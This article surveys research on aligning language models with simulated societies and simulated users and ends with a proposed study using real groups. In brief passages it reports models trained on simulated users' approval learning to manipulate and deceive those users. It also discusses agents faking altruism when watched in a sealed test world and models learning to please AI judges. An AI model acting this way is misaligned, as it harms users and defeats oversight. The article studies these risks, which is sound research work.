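A developer can add a rule the office staff have approved, such as taking turns writing the minutes, to the assistant's prompt. Developers also train models on examples of good and bad answers. Usually people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes answers of that kind more likely. Developers who use simulated peers want them to replace the people comparing answers, and sometimes the reward model as well.

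### Stable Alignment

An early attempt was Stable Alignment, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*. They argue that people learn norms by interacting and adjusting to feedback, whereas language models train in isolation. Their simulated society has 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. They ran it three times, each time with a different OpenAI model behind the agents, and used 9,662 controversial questions from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had released. For each question:

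1. One agent drafts an answer, after looking up its own earlier answers to similar questions.
2. Nearby agents rate the draft and explain their ratings.
3. The first agent revises its answer in the light of these comments.
4. Observer agents, which run on ChatGPT and have no memory, rate the answers for alignment with social values and for engagement.

The simulation stops when the product of the two average ratings no longer rises. It produced 169,000 training examples for the pupil, a small model called Alpaca. Training had three stages:

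- **Imitation.** The model sees several answers to the same question and learns to favour the one with the highest rating.
- **Self-critic.** It learns to write the kind of comments that the peers wrote.
- **Realignment.** It sees a bad answer and learns to write a comment on it, followed by a better answer.

The first and third stages use a contrastive loss. A loss is a number that the model is trained to reduce, and an answer's loss is low when the model is likely to give that answer.

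total loss = loss of best answer + λ × sum of penalties for the other answers

penalty = loss of best answer - loss of other answer + M × difference in ratings (or 0 if this is negative)

Liu and colleagues recommend setting λ to 0.2. Suppose M is 0.1 and the peers have rated three answers to the question of who should take the minutes.

| Answer | Rating | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 7 | 1.5 | – |
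| Ask for a volunteer | 6 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Ask a woman | 3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The total loss is 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.54. The model is equally likely to give either of the lower-rated answers, but the formula penalizes only "ask a woman", because its much lower rating requires a bigger gap. If the peers had given "ask a woman" the 7, the model would have learned to give that answer under the same formula.

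Liu and colleagues tested the result on six benchmarks. Human raters scored the first two from 1 to 10, and the scores on the other four are the share of correct choices.

| Benchmark | Alpaca | Reward-model training | Stable Alignment | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness questions | 5.49 | 5.69 | 7.35 | 7.72 |
| The same questions with a bad answer attached | 2.52 | 5.22 | 8.23 | 8.43 |
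| Moral Stories (moral and immoral actions) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MIC (moral rules of thumb in conversation) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ETHICS (duties and reasonable requests) | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

These are large gains, but the reward-model version also learned from the simulated society. The comparison therefore shows that Stable Alignment made better use of simulated feedback, but it does not show whether simulated feedback is as good as human feedback. Some competing methods scored almost as high as Stable Alignment. One that learns from ranked answers scored 0.63 on ETHICS and 0.74 on Moral Stories.

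The second benchmark was meant to test resistance to attack. It attaches a bad answer to each question, a format very similar to what the model is trained on in the realignment stage. Without that stage, the score falls from 8.23 to 6.59, so some of the apparent robustness may come from familiarity with the format.

The peers were also larger models, and at least some of them had already gone through alignment training, so part of what the pupil learned was probably human feedback passed on indirectly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such models may mostly reflect mainstream values, and that norms in their simulated society are fixed.

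The models are very old by current standards, and later researchers have extended the idea in several ways. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) moved from single questions to whole conversations in *SOTOPIA-π*, such as a negotiation between a buyer and a seller. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes starting much earlier, by writing some of a model's first training data as dialogues in which the model is a student, peer or family member. It argues that by the time developers usually add values, the model has already absorbed a chaotic mixture of perspectives.

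### One model in every role

MATRIX, which Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, needs only the model in training, whereas Stable Alignment needs a society of stronger models. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to pick a woman to take the minutes, and the model drafts a message that does so. The model then plays the manager who sends the message, the woman who receives it and a colleague who overhears. It also plays a "modulator", which rejects impossible actions, decides who can see what and notes any harm. The model then reads a summary of the consequences and revises its draft. Pang and colleagues fine-tune the model on these revised answers so that it no longer has to run a simulation before it replies.

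A MATRIX-trained model beat Stable Alignment in 73 to 80 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4 on four sets of questions, most of them harmful requests. In 875 ratings, human volunteers preferred a smaller version to GPT-4 overall. This is good evidence that the method makes a model's answers less harmful. However, the human comparison used only one set of harmful requests, and people who agree that a chatbot shouldn't help with fraud may disagree about many other issues.

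Pang and colleagues say that the method activates what the model already knows about norms and adds no new knowledge. If the model imagines that the woman is happy to take the minutes, it has no reason to revise the draft. They also prove that MATRIX does better than a fixed written critique under certain conditions. One condition is that the simulated criticisms work at least as well together as any one does alone, which might fail if one good objection gets lost among several bad ones.

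### Inferring a policy and selecting agents

In both of these designs, the simulated people comment on the assistant's answers. *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) instead had the assistant watch simulated users and work out their unstated policy. The users played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Each user had a hidden instruction, such as to make selfish offers. After each round of games, a language model read the record and revised the assistant's written policy.

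The assistant's offers closely matched the users' after a single revision. When 80 per cent of users were selfish and 20 per cent altruistic, about 80 per cent of runs produced a selfish assistant and the rest an altruistic one. The assistant matched the group's proportions only across runs, because in each run it adopted one faction's policy and ignored the other's.

The assistant did worse when players had to divide grams of medicine instead of dollars. It had learned a selfish policy from the games about dollars, but in the medicine games its offers moved strongly towards the altruistic policy that the researchers had given it as a default. A few games about money are consistent with both "be selfish" and "be selfish with money". In a real group the second rule might well be correct, since people who bargain hard over cash may share medicine. The assistant could learn which rule applies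 only by seeing games about medicine or by asking the players.

*Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) simulates agents living under norms that change over time. In its simulation, EvolutionaryAgent, each decade from 2000 to 2050 has its own norm, such as putting environmental sustainability first. An AI observer scores agents on their behaviour and their answers to a questionnaire. The highest-scoring agents survive and produce offspring, which replace the lowest-scoring agents. The offspring combine their parents' personas, careers and worldviews, with some mutations. Agents that only learned from feedback scored worse whenever the norm changed. The evolving population's scores stayed fairly stable, because it usually contained some agents that already suited the next norm.

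In their main experiments, Li and colleagues fixed the norms and questionnaires in advance, although in principle the behaviour of successful agents shapes the next norm. The results therefore show how agents adapt to norms but provide little evidence about how norms arise. Selection would remove agents that objected to a fixed norm, even if the norm were that women take the minutes.

| Design | Source of feedback | What changes | Where the norm comes from |
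|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Alignment | Agents that run on larger models | The pupil model | The larger models' judgement |
| MATRIX | The model itself, in several roles | The model | What the model already knows |
| Social Contract AI | Simulated users' games | A written policy | Researchers' instructions to the users |
| EvolutionaryAgent | An AI observer | Which agents survive | Mostly a list fixed in advance |

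In none of the four does the norm come directly from an actual group of people.

### Sealed worlds

Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* makes a more ambitious proposal, though it reports no experiment. Cannell expects advanced AI to learn much as the brain does, and infers that engineers could reproduce and improve the mechanisms that make people care about each other. They would test each design in a sealed simulated world whose inhabitants know nothing about computers, so the agents could not work out that they were in a simulation and would have no reason to fake altruism for the engineers. The engineers would observe how each agent treated others as it gained power, and keep the most altruistic designs.

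"LOVE" stands for "learning others' values or empowerment." Empowerment means increasing people's ability to get whatever they want, which an agent can attempt without knowing what that is.

Under this proposal, a design that turned out to be ruthless would harm nobody outside the simulation, which is an advantage. But today's language models learn from text full of references to computers, so developers would have to train the agents on something else. The agents' kindness might also depend on conditions in the sealed world, such as having neighbours who can retaliate. Cannell's argument holds only if an agent remains altruistic after it leaves and learns that its whole world was a test. The engineers could not test this without revealing the simulation to the agent.

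### Simulated users

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has the narrower aim of training an assistant through conversations with one simulated user at a time. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, so a clarifying question can earn a high score even though it solves nothing immediately.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on whether such training helps real users. The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. AI judges scored the conversations during training. Afterwards, 283 people compared pairs of assistants while working on a blog post, a story or a personal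 statement.

| Assistant | AI judges' score with role-playing user | AI judges' score with fine-tuned user | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user and 12 with the more realistic simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. A developer who relied on the AI judges would have reported a large improvement. The human study covered only writing tasks, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

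Giving the role-playing user a personality somewhat improved the assistant's results on a benchmark of real requests, but running that user on a larger model made no significant difference. When the simulator was fine-tuned, a larger model did produce a better assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more fluently without behaving more like people.

Language models playing users are easier for AI agents to serve than real people are. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real users, but 82 to 84 per cent when frontier models played the users. They trained a user simulator on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they wrote each message. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as gradually changing a request or refusing to clarify it.

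Agents that practised with this simulator scored 29.5 on average across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. Notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. The improvement appeared with all nine users in the final test, none of which the agents had met in training. However, all nine were language models, so the study lacks the human comparison that Suh and colleagues made.

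Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built a simulated user that also rates the assistant. Before each message, it privately writes an assessment of the assistant's last reply and scores the reply from 1 to 5. These ratings are useful because people seldom say what they think of a reply. In the conversations they used, about 14 per cent of users' follow-up messages criticised the assistant and only 1 per cent praised it. Training on the private scores worked about as well as training with a separate AI judge and used less than half the computing power.

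These studies mostly measure helpfulness. The closest any of them comes to measuring norms is a checklist in Suh and colleagues' benchmark that includes neutrality and cultural sensitivity. AI judges scored this checklist too, and those two qualities were among the ones that improved most after training with the fine-tuned simulated user.

### When models grade each other

In many of these designs, the simulated peers, the judge and the model being trained are all language models. If they share a bias, the peers approve of answers because of that bias, the model learns to give such answers, and the judge scores the result as an improvement. As with simulated participants in an experiment, adding more peers that run on the same model would not correct the bias.

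Wang and colleagues' *SOTOPIA-π* shows how far an AI evaluator's scores can drift from human ratings. GPT-4 generated the social tasks, demonstrated how to handle them and selected the conversations used to train another model. On difficult tasks, GPT-4 then scored the trained model's success at 5.71 out of 10, almost equal to its own 5.89, while human raters gave the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25. The human ratings also showed that training had helped, but the gap between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings widened as training went on.

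The ratings in Naous and colleagues' study have a similar weakness. They used Gemini to guess what users were thinking from logs of real conversations, then trained the simulator on these guesses. In one test, the simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.49 for Gemini playing a user. Gemini had an unfair advantage because it had also produced the reference ratings. However, the simulators also predicted scores from real users better than models of the same size that were told to play users without this training.

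*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) goes further towards a closed loop. One model checks the output of a social simulation, others explain and correct the faults, and the system then trains the simulated people on the corrections. Over four rounds, two small models improved by 3.0 to 3.7 per cent. An AI judge measured the improvement, so part of it may come from the models learning to produce what AI judges score highly. People can take over any step, and it would help if they did the final scoring.

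A model can also learn to exploit whoever gives it feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that models trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate those users, even when only 2 per cent of them were vulnerable.

Using a different company's model as the judge removes some of the circularity. People are still needed to catch errors that both models learned from similar text, and mistakes about customs that appear in neither model's training data.

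### A test with real groups

An experiment could expose a shared bias by combining Suh and colleagues' method with groups whose norms are unusual. Suppose researchers recruited a number of offices, clubs and online communities:

1. They ask language models to predict each group's norms, and pick out the cases where most of the models are wrong. A shared bias is invisible wherever the models happen to be right.
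2. They train four copies of one assistant. The first learns from simulated members, the second from real members, and the third from simulated members fitted to records of the group. The fourth learns from a single model's ratings, without any simulated society.
3. They give all four copies and the untrained assistant new situations. Members who took no part in the training compare the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them.
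4. An AI judge compares the same answers.

If the AI judge preferred the first copy to the untrained assistant and the members did not, the training would have taught the assistant to write responses that other models prefer. If the first copy also repeated the mistakes from step 1, a shared bias would be the likely cause. If the first and fourth copies tied, the simulated society would have added nothing beyond one model's opinion. If members liked the first copy as much as the second, simulated peers would be a reasonable substitute for real ones, at least in those groups.

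To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that members prefer one assistant 55 per cent of the time, the study would need about 780 independent comparisons. It would need more if several judgements came from the same person or from people in the same office, because those judgements would not be fully independent.

Comparing answers on a screen could still miss what happens when a group uses an assistant over time. The researchers could randomly assign each group one of the assistants to use for a few months and record what changes. In the office, they would count how often each person took the minutes and ask everyone in private whether the arrangement was fair. They should report the men's and women's answers separately, so that the overall result does not hide the women's objections.
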